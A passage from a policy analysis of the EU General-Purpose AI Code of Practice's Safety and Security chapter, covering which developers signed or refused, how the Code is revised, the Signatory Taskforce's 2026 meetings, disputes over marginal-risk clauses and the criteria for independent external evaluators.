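On a few points, the chapter requires less than some companies had already promised. Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in March, committed it to a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. G42 promised an annual external review of its policy. The chapter requires a review every 12 months but lets the company carry it out itself.

Anthropic had also promised to publish any change to its policy before the change took effect. The chapter lets a company report a change to the AI Office after adopting it, and does not always require the company to publish the change.

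Despite these gaps, the chapter still matters for a company like Anthropic, which could withdraw its own promises at any time. A common minimum will also usually be lower than the best individual policy. But on these points the chapter would not stop a leading company from weakening its policies towards the level of the others. The chapter mainly raised standards for companies that had promised little and increased what all companies had to tell a regulator.

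Mistral AI, a French developer, is an example of the first group. It had agreed to the Seoul commitments, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, lists it among the companies that had not published a safety policy. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Both signed the Code. If either had a model with systemic risk, it would have to produce a complete Framework, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could start from an existing document. The Future of Life Institute found a similar, widening gap in conduct between a few motivated companies that were adopting stronger controls and others that neglected basic safeguards.

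### Who signed and who refused

Most of the large Western developers signed, which might suggest that the chapter did not demand a great deal that was new. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

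The total overstates support for this chapter. The Chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers had models with systemic risk. If so, even if all of them signed, at least 14 of the 29 companies had no such model, and accepting the chapter required almost nothing of them.

A better test is how many companies with safety policies signed. Of the 12 in METR's comparison, seven accepted the Safety and Security chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, Nvidia, G42, Magic and South Korea's Naver did not sign. Having a safety policy therefore did not ensure that a company signed, though some of these five may have had no model that the chapter would cover.

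#### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also agreed with the European companies that had asked for a delay, and warned that such overreach would "throttle" the development and release of advanced models in Europe. The law firm UGGC Avocats (2025) quotes his statement in full.

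Kaplan complained that the Code went beyond the law, which is different from going beyond what companies already did. A rule can do either without the other. Deadlines for reporting incidents were new to companies, for instance, but the Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". Kaplan did not name a chapter or a Measure, so it is unclear from his statement whether Meta objected more to the safety rules or to the copyright rules. Meta could, however, have signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did, but chose not to.

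The chapter would have required substantive changes at Meta. Its safety policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so it would have had to add manipulation and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta a D for risk assessment and advised it to do much more risk assessment and publish the results. Meta rejected this Code and the supervision that came with it, but it kept its own safety policy and issued a new version on 14 July, four days before Kaplan's announcement.

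#### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced at the end of July that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and described the copyright provisions as overreach. As the European Commission notes, xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

xAI signed only one of the three chapters, and it chose the longest and most demanding one. One explanation is that xAI thought the chapter's content reasonable. Another is that the other two chapters would have burdened it more, in particular by limiting the data it could train on. xAI's statement supports both explanations.

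xAI's decision to sign does not fit the idea that companies signed because they already met the requirements. xAI had only a draft policy when the Chairs finished the Code, and its F for risk assessment was the lowest grade among the five Western companies in the index. Meta had a finished policy and a slightly better grade, but refused to sign. At least for these two companies, distance from the chapter's requirements did not predict which would sign.

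### What the signatures reveal about the burden

There is a good argument that so many companies would not have signed the Code if complying were expensive. They knew the text well, had lawyers to estimate the work, and could have declined as Meta did. Three of the developers with the most advanced models signed, and they already had policies and testing teams. The Ada Lovelace Institute had said that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost only a small fraction of what companies spent on the computing power to train these models. If that was right, even new requirements such as incident deadlines would have cost them little money, though they might still have increased legal exposure or taken up management time.

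Google and Mistral AI both signed the Code, but they acted as if they expected the new rules to burden them, which complicates this argument. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the company would sign but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He mentioned requirements that might expose trade secrets and steps that might slow approvals. Mistral had joined the call to postpone the Act's main duties by two years.

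Companies still had reasons to sign, because signatories could expect lighter supervision than other companies and leniency in the first year, and they could withdraw at any time. Signing in the summer of 2025 therefore committed a company to fairly little in the short term.

Some companies may have overestimated the protection that signing brought, which would have given them more reason to sign. UGGC Avocats and CSET both wrote in July 2025 that signatories would benefit from a presumption of conformity, but the Code does not provide one.

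The Act's duties applied whether or not a company signed, so a provider of a model with systemic risk was choosing between following the chapter and designing its own way to comply. It would sign if following the chapter looked cheaper or safer, even if both options were expensive. Its signature is therefore evidence of how the two options compared, but much weaker evidence of how far the chapter was from the company's existing practice.

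Meta's refusal is limited evidence for the same reason. Meta may have found the requirements too heavy, but it may equally have expected to satisfy the AI Office with its own methods, or wanted to keep its freedom to challenge the Commission's reading of the Act. A company that refuses on legal grounds can be closer to meeting the chapter's requirements than one that signs and then has to build its testing almost from scratch.

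## The rules for revising the Code, set in summer 2025

In March 2025 the Chairs first proposed a way to revise the Code, in Appendix 2 of the third draft. The proposal was a recommendation to the AI Office, which would look after the text once the Chairs had finished it. Maiziere (2025), in *EU's AI Code of Practice*, a summary for the British trade association techUK, took the appendix as an acknowledgement that the Code would have to change along with the technology.

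### What the Chairs asked for

Appendix 2 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three mechanisms:

1. **A regular review every two years.** It would be thorough enough to allow "a comprehensive overhaul". The AI Office would organise it and assess the new text, which providers could then sign.
2. **Guidance from the AI Office.** The Code would be read in the light of this guidance, so that it could reflect new best practices and standards. The Chairs thought a two-yearly review unsuited to this task.
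3. **Emergency updates.** These would serve to prevent "an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm" or to limit its effects. The AI Office would check afterwards whether each update had been necessary.

The Chairs did not say who would issue an emergency update or how companies would adopt it, and they asked participants to suggest a method and a suitable forum.

Regular updates appealed to groups that wanted different things from the Code. The Ada Lovelace Institute hoped that updates would make the Code stricter over time. Hugging Face, in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, called them essential because companies could then concentrate on immediate risks without having to predict the technology years ahead. It suggested making three of the four compulsory risks optional, at least until the first review: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation,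 and loss of control. It argued that there was not yet an established scientific method for showing due diligence on these risks.

That suggestion depends on a later review being able to put the risks back easily. Companies have to sign each new version of the Code, and they have less reason to sign one that adds duties than one that removes them. A risk taken off the compulsory list in 2025 might therefore have been hard to restore in 2027, even with better evidence. The Chairs kept all four risks on the list.

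The final chapter has no appendix on updating. Its Appendix 2 deals with models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The Chairs instead repeated their request that the Commission present an updating mechanism together with the Code, in a statement at publication that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

### What the AI Office promised

The European Commission (2025) described the AI Office's plans for revising the Code in a few sentences of its questions and answers for companies considering signing. It did not present a full mechanism. The table compares these plans with the Chairs' two requests.

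| Subject | Chairs, March 2025 | Chairs, July 2025 | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every two years | At regular intervals, "such as every 2 years" | At least every two years |
| Depth | Enough for a full overhaul | Not necessarily as deep as the first drafting | May propose a streamlined process |
| Who takes part | Not specified | Stakeholders, including independent experts | Signatories receive the new text; no other group named |
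| Emergency updates | Yes, method undecided | Yes, in "very rare and exceptional cases", effective immediately | Not mentioned |
| Guidance | To support companies in applying the Code | On an ongoing basis | May issue it "as appropriate" |

The AI Office accepted the Chairs' interval but promised only to review the Code. After a review, it "may" facilitate a formal update, but it can also leave the Code unchanged without breaking its promise.

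The AI Office named three possible reasons for an update: technological developments, changes in the risks, and "experience with the application of the AI Act rules". The last improves on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose preamble mentioned advances in technology, emerging standards, societal changes and new systemic risks, but not experience. It is also the closest the AI Office has come to promising to learn from what companies report. The Office did not promise to publish the experience that led to a change, so outsiders may not be able to tell which of the three reasons applied.

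The Chairs got less of what they wanted on participation. Independent experts wrote the original Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, but the AI Office has not said who would write an update. It could appoint new Chairs, write the text itself or start from proposals by signatories. Signatories are the only group sure to see the updated text before it takes effect, so they are in a better position than in 2024.

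The AI Office may have left out emergency updates because a voluntary text cannot take immediate effect for companies that each have to sign it first. The Chairs' idea would have worked only if signatories had agreed in advance to accept emergency changes they had not seen, and few companies would likely have done that. In an emergency, the AI Office would have to rely on guidance, on signatories' existing duties to reassess their models, or on its powers under the Act.

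### Four ways in which a signatory's duties can change

The Code's requirements can change in four ways, one of which is a formal update. The four differ a good deal in who controls them.

| Route | Who starts it | Who is consulted | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal update | The AI Office | Signatories; others if the AI Office wishes | Companies that sign the new text |
| Guidance | The AI Office | No fixed group | Signatories, through the way the chapter is read |
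| Terms such as "state of the art" | Anyone who develops a better method | Nobody | Signatories, and other providers in part |
| Harmonised standard | The Commission, by a request to the European standards bodies | The AI Board and stakeholders, then the standards bodies' members | Nobody, but following it brings a presumption of conformity |

#### Guidance

AI Office guidance can change what signatories have to do without their signing again. In one of the recitals, signatories accept that the chapter is to be read "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". This includes guidance issued after a company signed. Under the same recital, the chapter should also be read in a way that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This helps the AI Office where the wording allows both a strict and a lenient reading.

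For example, a company must finish updating its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office could state in guidance that it considers four weeks reasonable in most cases. It could not plausibly use guidance to add an eleventh Commitment, because the recital concerns how to interpret the chapter and guidance is not law. A company could also dispute an interpretation, ultimately before the EU courts.

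The AI Office can issue guidance quickly because it has not committed to consulting on it first. But it could also use guidance to loosen a requirement after talking mainly to the companies concerned. A formal update would at least let outsiders compare two versions of the Code.

#### Terms that move by themselves

The Chairs planned for some requirements to change without a decision by the AI Office. Under the "Future-Proof" principle in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code could refer to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases, risk registers and consensus standards. The Chairs also expected that some models, such as those that power AI agents, might later need their own Measures, which would require a formal update.

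In the final chapter, a better test can become part of what the terms "state of the art" and "appropriate" require. Leaving the Code would not fully exempt a company from keeping up with better tests, because Article 55 of the Act also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

The weakness of this route is that nobody announces when the standard has changed. A company may think a new test is still experimental while the AI Office considers it state of the art. They might discover the disagreement only when the AI Office questions a Model Report, after the model is on sale. Guidance could settle such disagreements earlier. If the AI Office noticed in several Model Reports that a certain test kept missing a dangerous capability, it could declare the test insufficient for all signatories. This would be the fastest way to turn what companies report into a new requirement, and no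 company would have to sign anything.

#### A harmonised standard

The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code is meant to fill the gap until European standards exist. Under the Act, the Commission consults the AI Board and stakeholders, then asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. Their technical committees, which include many company experts, draft it. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which signatories of the Code do not get.

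Once a standard exists, providers can no longer rely on the Code, but Article 55(2) does not specify what happens if the standard covers only some of the duties, such as cybersecurity but not evaluations. The Chairs expected a gradual transition. They wrote in the third draft that the Code might need updates to prepare for future standards. Under the final chapter, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

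When the third draft came out, *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, expected standards from August 2027. That date now looks optimistic. In early October 2026, providers of general-purpose models still had no harmonised standard to follow, and the standards for high-risk systems, which were started earlier, were so late that they helped delay the rules that depended on them. If the standards for general-purpose models were finished in 2027, their completion would coincide with the first review of the Code. The reviewers might then spend much of their time fitting the Code to the standards rather than considering what they had learned from two years of Model Reports.

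### Signing again and withdrawing

Formal updates can make the largest changes, but they depend on the signatories' consent. The AI Office will share a new text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time.

The AI Office has not explained what happens to a signatory that stays in the Code but does not sign an update. The simplest reading is that it remains a signatory of the 2025 text. The AI Office would then supervise some companies against the old version and others against the new one. The Commission could end this by finding that the old version no longer adequately covered the Act, since providers can rely only on a code that it has assessed as adequate. But it would then have to reject a text it had approved, and companies that had followed that text would lose their benefits because they objected to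 one change.

The chapter states that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. If outside evaluators keep reporting that they ran out of time, the first review could lead the AI Office to propose an update with a firm minimum of 40 days. A company that plans to release a new model every few months would have a strong reason to refuse the update.

If that company left the Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office how its own measures satisfied the Act, for instance through a gap analysis. This could be a lot of work for a company that had never signed, but for a former signatory that still did everything else in the Code, the only gap would be 20 days of testing. Refusing an update therefore takes much less work than refusing the whole Code did in 2025.

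The European Commission warns that the company could also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. This warning is credible only if the AI Office has enough staff to make the requests and follow them up. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, but it would have to prove a breach of the Act, and a refusal to sign the Code would not be enough.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code is not intended to impose new obligations, which limits what an update can add. The AI Office would have to present 40 days of testing as a reasonable way to fulfil Article 55. If the article did require about that much testing, the company would have to comply whether or not it had signed the Code. If 40 days went further than the law, the company could refuse with little legal risk.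 Most disputes would probably fall between these two cases, because Article 55 is so general.

The pressure is probably sufficient for clarifications and modest additions. Signatories have already organised their work around the Code, so leaving over a small change would rarely be worth the trouble. The pressure looks too weak for an expensive change that several of the largest developers oppose. The AI Office would not want to publish a new Code that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to sign, and the companies know this. The Office might therefore remove the requirement from the draft before inviting anyone to sign. Outsiders would then see that many companies had signed the new version, but not what had been dropped to get their signatures.

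### The adequacy assessment and the date of the first review

On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the Commission's opinion, and the European Commission's page about the Board now lists the Board's own assessment. The Commission had asked existing providers to sign before that date. Many therefore had to decide before they knew for certain that they could rely on the Code.

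The Commission and the Board assessed only whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which they could do by comparing the two texts. They could not yet judge whether the Measures reduced any risk, because hardly anyone had applied them.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission's opinion was that the Code remained subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation. CADE adds that the opinion repeats the two-year interval and discusses the lack of performance indicators. The Code still received a positive assessment, as the Act calls for indicators only where appropriate. But the lack of indicators will make the first review harder, because the Commission and the Board have to monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives and have no agreed figures for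 judging this.

The AI Office has not named the day from which the two years run. The first review is due by 10 July 2027 if they run from the Code's publication, which the European Commission announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), or by 1 August 2027 if they run from the adequacy assessment. It is also unclear whether the AI Office must finish the review by the deadline or only start it. As of early October 2026, there was no public sign that the review had begun.

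Drafting the first Code took a little over nine months, from the opening plenary to publication. A review of the same depth would have to start in autumn 2026 to finish by July 2027, while a streamlined one could start as late as the new year. Starting later would allow more time to see how enforcement works. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so a review that began immediately could draw on a year of company reports but very little experience of enforcing the rules.

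### What happened to the disinformation code

The EU has already taken one comparable text, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, through a full revision. The Chairs listed this voluntary code for online platforms, advertisers and others among their sources for the first draft of the general-purpose AI Code. The industry wrote the original text, which Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, together with advertising associations. A sounding board of media organisations, researchers and fact-checkers objected at the time that it had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement.

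The Commission published its assessment in September 2020. It found that the code had made the platforms more open about their policies, but that they applied it unevenly across services and countries. The code lacked common definitions and suitable performance indicators, so the Commission could not tell from the companies' reports how well their measures worked. In May 2021 the Commission issued guidance on what a stronger code should contain, and 34 signatories adopted a new version in June 2022.

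The new version had 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signatories had to report figures for individual member states, and the large platforms had to report every six months. The revision also provided for a public website with all the reports, better data access for researchers, and a permanent task force, chaired by the Commission, to keep the code up to date. The AI Code's Signatory Taskforce has a similar role.

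This revision is good evidence that a voluntary EU code can be improved through experience. Companies reported on what they had done, the Commission identified what was missing from the reports, and the next version required it. The process was slow, with the new text arriving 21 months after the assessment and nearly four years after the first signatures. Indicators were added to the disinformation code after the Commission found that it could not judge the companies without them, whereas the Chairs of the AI Code removed its indicators before anyone had tried them.

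Companies could still leave the code after the revision. Twitter signed the 2022 version but left in May 2023. Early that year, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it had submitted a report that the Commission criticised for lacking data. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, responded to Twitter's departure by saying that its obligations remained. He was referring to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that from August 2023 would require the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

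In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators brought the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. The code is now a benchmark for judging whether a large platform has dealt properly with the risks of disinformation, and independent auditors check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. Signing is still voluntary, and X, formerly Twitter, did not rejoin.

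The change also gave companies a chance to reconsider what they had signed, and several large platforms dropped some of their commitments before it took effect. In January 2025 Google's Kent Walker told the Commission that the company would withdraw from all its fact-checking commitments. Six months later he announced that Google would sign the AI Code. The fact-checking commitments stayed in the disinformation code but no longer applied to Google.

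Companies would find it harder to leave the AI Code than Twitter found it to leave the disinformation code. Twitter left three months before the duties in the Digital Services Act applied to it, whereas a company that left the AI Code today would be subject to Article 55 from the first day. Signatories of the disinformation code can also choose among its commitments, but for the AI Code, the AI Office mentions opting out only of whole chapters. A company that rejected a single new Measure would apparently have to give up the benefits of the entire Safety and Security chapter. This should discourage companies from leaving over minor points. But if a company objects strongly to one Measure, it could stop adhering to all the others too.

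## The first year of use: company reports, signatory meetings and official readings (August 2025 to October 2026)

The AI Office promised that if a signatory did not carry out every Measure immediately after signing, it would assume the company was acting in good faith and help it reach full compliance. The promise covered the year before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

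The Commission had told the companies that asked for a delay that there would be no grace period. Lawyers who advise providers, including Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, used the term "grace period" anyway. Both descriptions are defensible, since the duties already applied but a company that fell short of them risked little more than a conversation with the AI Office. Consistent with this, the Commission wrote in its invitation to sign that providers "signal their intent to adhere" with their signatures, although it wanted someone with the authority to bind the company to sign the form.

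A year without fines could have helped the AI Office learn, since a company has less reason to hide a failed test from a regulator that cannot punish it. But the company also has less reason to finish the work the Code calls for. Most of the evidence on which effect was stronger is in confidential documents at the AI Office.

### What signatories published

Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public therefore still learns about their practices mainly from safety policies and system cards, which the larger developers were already publishing before the Code.

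Even a new document from 2026 is weak evidence of the Code's influence. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, information about their risk assessments. A company can write one text for both California and the EU. An outsider who finds a new passage on reporting incidents, for example, usually cannot tell whether the company wrote it because of the Code, SB 53 or both.

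*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code. Such an account helps a regulator because it links each of the company's procedures to the duty it is supposed to fulfil. But, as with Stelling and colleagues' comparison of company documents with the third draft, a relevant procedure may still fall short of the Measure. A company that writes its own comparison also has an interest in finding a match. To show that the Code had changed anything, OpenAI would have to identify what it began doing after July 2025 or would stop doing without the Code.

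Outsiders can check some of what signatories claim. They can compare two published versions of a policy to see which promises the company removed, ask a named evaluator whether it tested a model before release, and repeat some tests on the released model. But they normally cannot repeat a test on a version without safeguards, and they cannot tell whether a company left an unfavourable result out of its summary.

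The think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders with a similar complaint about the regulator's own position. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results.

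The AI Office is better placed than the public because it receives the Model Reports and can request more samples from the tests. But the samples a company selects and sends may not reveal every error. If the company's testers did not try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, the samples may look fine, and the AI Office would have to rerun the test, or have someone else rerun it, to find the mistake. This takes staff, computing power and access to the model, so meeting the letter's demand depends partly on funding.

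### The Signatory Taskforce

Since 30 January 2026, signatories have also had a standing forum, the Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission says its purpose is the coherent application of the Code. The AI Office chairs it, and a document called the Vademecum contains its rules of procedure and list of members.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, down from 28 on the earlier list. It also listed xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission did not explain the difference on the page, but warned there that some signatures might take time to appear. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still listed, so the fall made little difference to the Safety and Security chapter's coverage of the most advanced models.

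Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, so they are not in the Taskforce, even though their choices affect its members. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released models with downloadable weights, and such releases can exempt signatories' weaker models from the Commitment on security. The signatories can discuss in the Taskforce how to respond to these releases.

Academics and civil society groups took part in the drafting plenary, but they are not signatories either, so the Taskforce's membership resembles that of the 2024 and 2025 provider workshops more than the plenary's. Unlike the AI Taskforce, the permanent task force for the EU's disinformation code brought signatories together with national media regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. Outside experts in that group could question a platform's account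 of what was feasible, whereas in the AI Taskforce the AI Office has to do this.

Conversely, companies may speak more openly about a failed safeguard when campaigners are absent. But they may be at least as reluctant to describe a weakness to their competitors, who are present.

### Forecasts, manipulation and monitoring

On 27 March 2026 the Taskforce discussed two subjects from the chapter, harmful manipulation and forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers. METR's comparisons had found little on either subject in the signatories' policies that the Code could record.

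The choice of subjects is therefore modest evidence that the chapter made companies produce forecasts and assess manipulation for the first time, or at least write such work down for a regulator. The agenda alone does not show whether the companies had found good methods or were asking the AI Office to lower its expectations.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered both safety and copyright. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* attributes the presentation on monitoring to the AI Office. It reports that participants discussed marginal-risk clauses, but gives only the AI Office's conclusion. CADE's other summary also describes only the AI Office's position. The public record of the meeting does not show whether any signatory objected or offered evidence from its own models.

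The AI Office's presentation covered monitoring after release, which Measure 3.5 already requires as one of five parts of risk analysis. The other four are gathering general information about a risk, testing the model, tracing how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The AI Office explained how information about what people do with a model, and how the model behaves in use, can support this analysis and complement the tests before release.

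Suppose a company tests whether its model can plan a cyberattack from start to finish, and the model fails. After release, the company finds that users have split the work into small requests and combined the answers with other software. The original result is still correct, but the test was too narrow. The company should revise its account of how an attack could happen, raise its estimate of how likely one is and perhaps design a new test. If the finding materially undermines its stated reasons for accepting the risk, the company also has to update the Model Report.

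This is a good source of learning, because the company could hardly have got the same information from a laboratory. It has gaps, though, because a developer cannot see what happens to a model that others run on their own computers, and contracts may prevent it from keeping business customers' conversations. Users who intend harm will also try to look harmless. Finding no misuse in the records is therefore much weaker evidence than finding some.

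The chapter required monitoring from the start, and in the July discussion the AI Office added its view of how companies could do it well. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a 2026 article in the German trade press, presents the discussion as a stricter duty and suggests a more sudden shift, from a single test before release to continuous observation. It predicts that companies that only tested once would have to rebuild their procedures. CADE's summaries describe what usage data can contribute and mention no such new duty.

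### The dispute over marginal risk

The other safety subject in July was marginal-risk clauses in company policies. These clauses let a company relax its own safety rules because a competitor's model already poses the same danger. The company counts only the danger its model adds to what would exist without it.

The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by withholding the same help. It may also lose customers to the less careful company, which would then have a larger share of the market.

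This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies follow it. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1% while five developers all keep strong safeguards. One drops its safeguards, and the chance rises to 4%. When a second does the same, the chance rises only to 4.5%, because most attackers were already using the first company's model, so the second company can truthfully call its contribution small. If two more companies make the same calculation, the chance reaches 5.5%. The danger would hardly fall if the first company then restored its safeguards, since attackers could move to one of the other three.

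The chapter already allows some comparisons with other models. For example, it sets lighter duties for models that are similarly safe to a reference model. But a rival's untested and possibly dangerous model would not normally qualify as a reference model.

The chapter has no general exception that lets a signatory go ahead with a model because of competition. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks stemming from that model acceptable. A strict reader would say that a rival's conduct does not change the risks stemming from the company's own model. A lenient reader would answer that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may include the state of the market in them. If the AI Office accepted the lenient reading without limits, a signatory could satisfy Measure 4.2 by citing the conduct of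 the least careful developer in the world.

#### The clauses in company policies

Companies had written such clauses before the Code existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a footnote under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

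OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

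Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company dropped its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Unlike the older clauses, this exception applies even if no competitor has released anything dangerous, as long as one is close behind.

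#### The limits set by the AI Office

According to both of CADE's summaries, the AI Office said at the July meeting that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German article adds that the AI Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August 2026, the day after enforcement began, and tied the clauses to strict requirements on evidence and procedure. The article also claims that a company must document which rival model it uses for comparison, and that the AI Office may reject the company's evidence. CADE mentions neither of these last two points, so they are less certain.

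On paper, OpenAI's clause fits these limits fairly well. It requires the company to have evidence that the risks have changed, make a public announcement and keep a level of protection. To that extent, the AI Office asked signatories for roughly what OpenAI had already promised in 2025. This looks more like spreading the better company practice than inventing a new rule. The AI Office would still have to decide what counts as exceptional. If less careful developers release a dangerous model every few months, the condition in OpenAI's clause could be met most of the time.

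Anthropic's revision is harder to reconcile with the AI Office's position. Several companies compete closely at the front of AI development, so lacking a significant lead is ordinary for any of them, not an exceptional circumstance. One possible defence is that the clause concerns pausing development, whereas the AI Office may have meant the safeguards on released models. One of CADE's summaries describes companies changing their safety approach in response to rivals, while the other describes them advancing their models' capabilities. The second would cover a decision to continue development, as does the wording of Measure 4.2.

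The revision does not by itself put Anthropic in breach of the chapter. The company could keep developing a model if it finds the risks acceptable under the criteria in the Framework it gave the AI Office, or it could add safeguards before release. Its signature still commits it to Measure 4.2, whatever it removes from its own policy. The Code is potentially most useful in this situation, because Anthropic cannot change the Measure unilaterally, as it could its own promise.

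So far the AI Office has kept to its official reading despite the shift in company practice, but only in what it has said. After a leading signatory weakened its promise, the AI Office did not start treating competition as a normal reason to accept more risk. It did not rule the clauses out either, though the strict reading of Measure 4.2 would have allowed it to. Neither of CADE's summaries names a company whose clause passed or failed. The official reading would be tested more firmly if a company relied on such a clause in a Model Report and the AI Office refused to accept it, but the public might never hear of the refusal.

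The episode is also a plausible example of the AI Office learning from company documents. Several signatories had similar clauses in their policies, and the AI Office raised the matter with all of them at once without a formal update. The published summaries do not record what prompted the discussion. The clauses were public, so the AI Office could have found them without the reports that the Code requires.

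### Who counts as an independent evaluator

On 15 July 2026, two days before the July meeting, the AI Office held an online workshop to consult a different group on another vague term. The chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test many models before release. The AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on both their qualifications and their independence.

The AI Office had selected 20 organisations through a public call, and experts from 19 of them took part in the workshop, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It chose the organisations for their experience in evaluating models and their systemic risks, and for the quality of their thinking on AI governance. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risk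 and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants suggested clearer scoring and commented on how to measure financial and managerial independence. The AI Office answered their questions and concerns at the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October.

Financial independence is difficult because evaluators often depend on the developer for access to the model, and sometimes for payment. If the AI Office disqualified everyone who took a fee, few private evaluators might remain. A score can reflect degrees of independence. A government institute with its own budget would score high, while a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would score low, even if its staff were excellent.

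The scores could also affect how often companies skip outside testing on the ground that they found no qualified evaluator. Companies currently have considerable freedom to decide who is qualified. If the AI Office made clear that a dozen organisations met its criteria, a company that claimed to have found nobody would have to explain why none of them was suitable. But very strict criteria would leave fewer qualified evaluators and make the exemption easier to claim.

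This consultation was more open than the Taskforce in that organisations could apply to take part. But participants with experience in evaluating models may have an interest in the result, because the AI Office might later score them. Established evaluators could favour criteria that keep newcomers out, just as developers could favour ones that are cheap to meet.

The written report gives the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. Its legal status is somewhat unclear, because signatories have accepted that the chapter should be read in line with AI Office guidance, but the Office did not present these views as a final rule. A sensible company would follow them anyway, because the office that wrote them also assesses compliance.

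### The study of Commitment 8

A week later, on 28 October 2026, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which includes the AI Office, published a study of a single Commitment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. The Measure divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

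- **Oversight:** supervising how the company as a whole manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks in the work that creates them.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who own the risks and checking what they do.
- **Assurance:** telling the company's leadership whether the whole process works.

Banks and insurers divide responsibility similarly, so that the people who profit from taking a risk are not the only ones who judge it. Under Measure 8.2, each group must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns a healthy risk culture.

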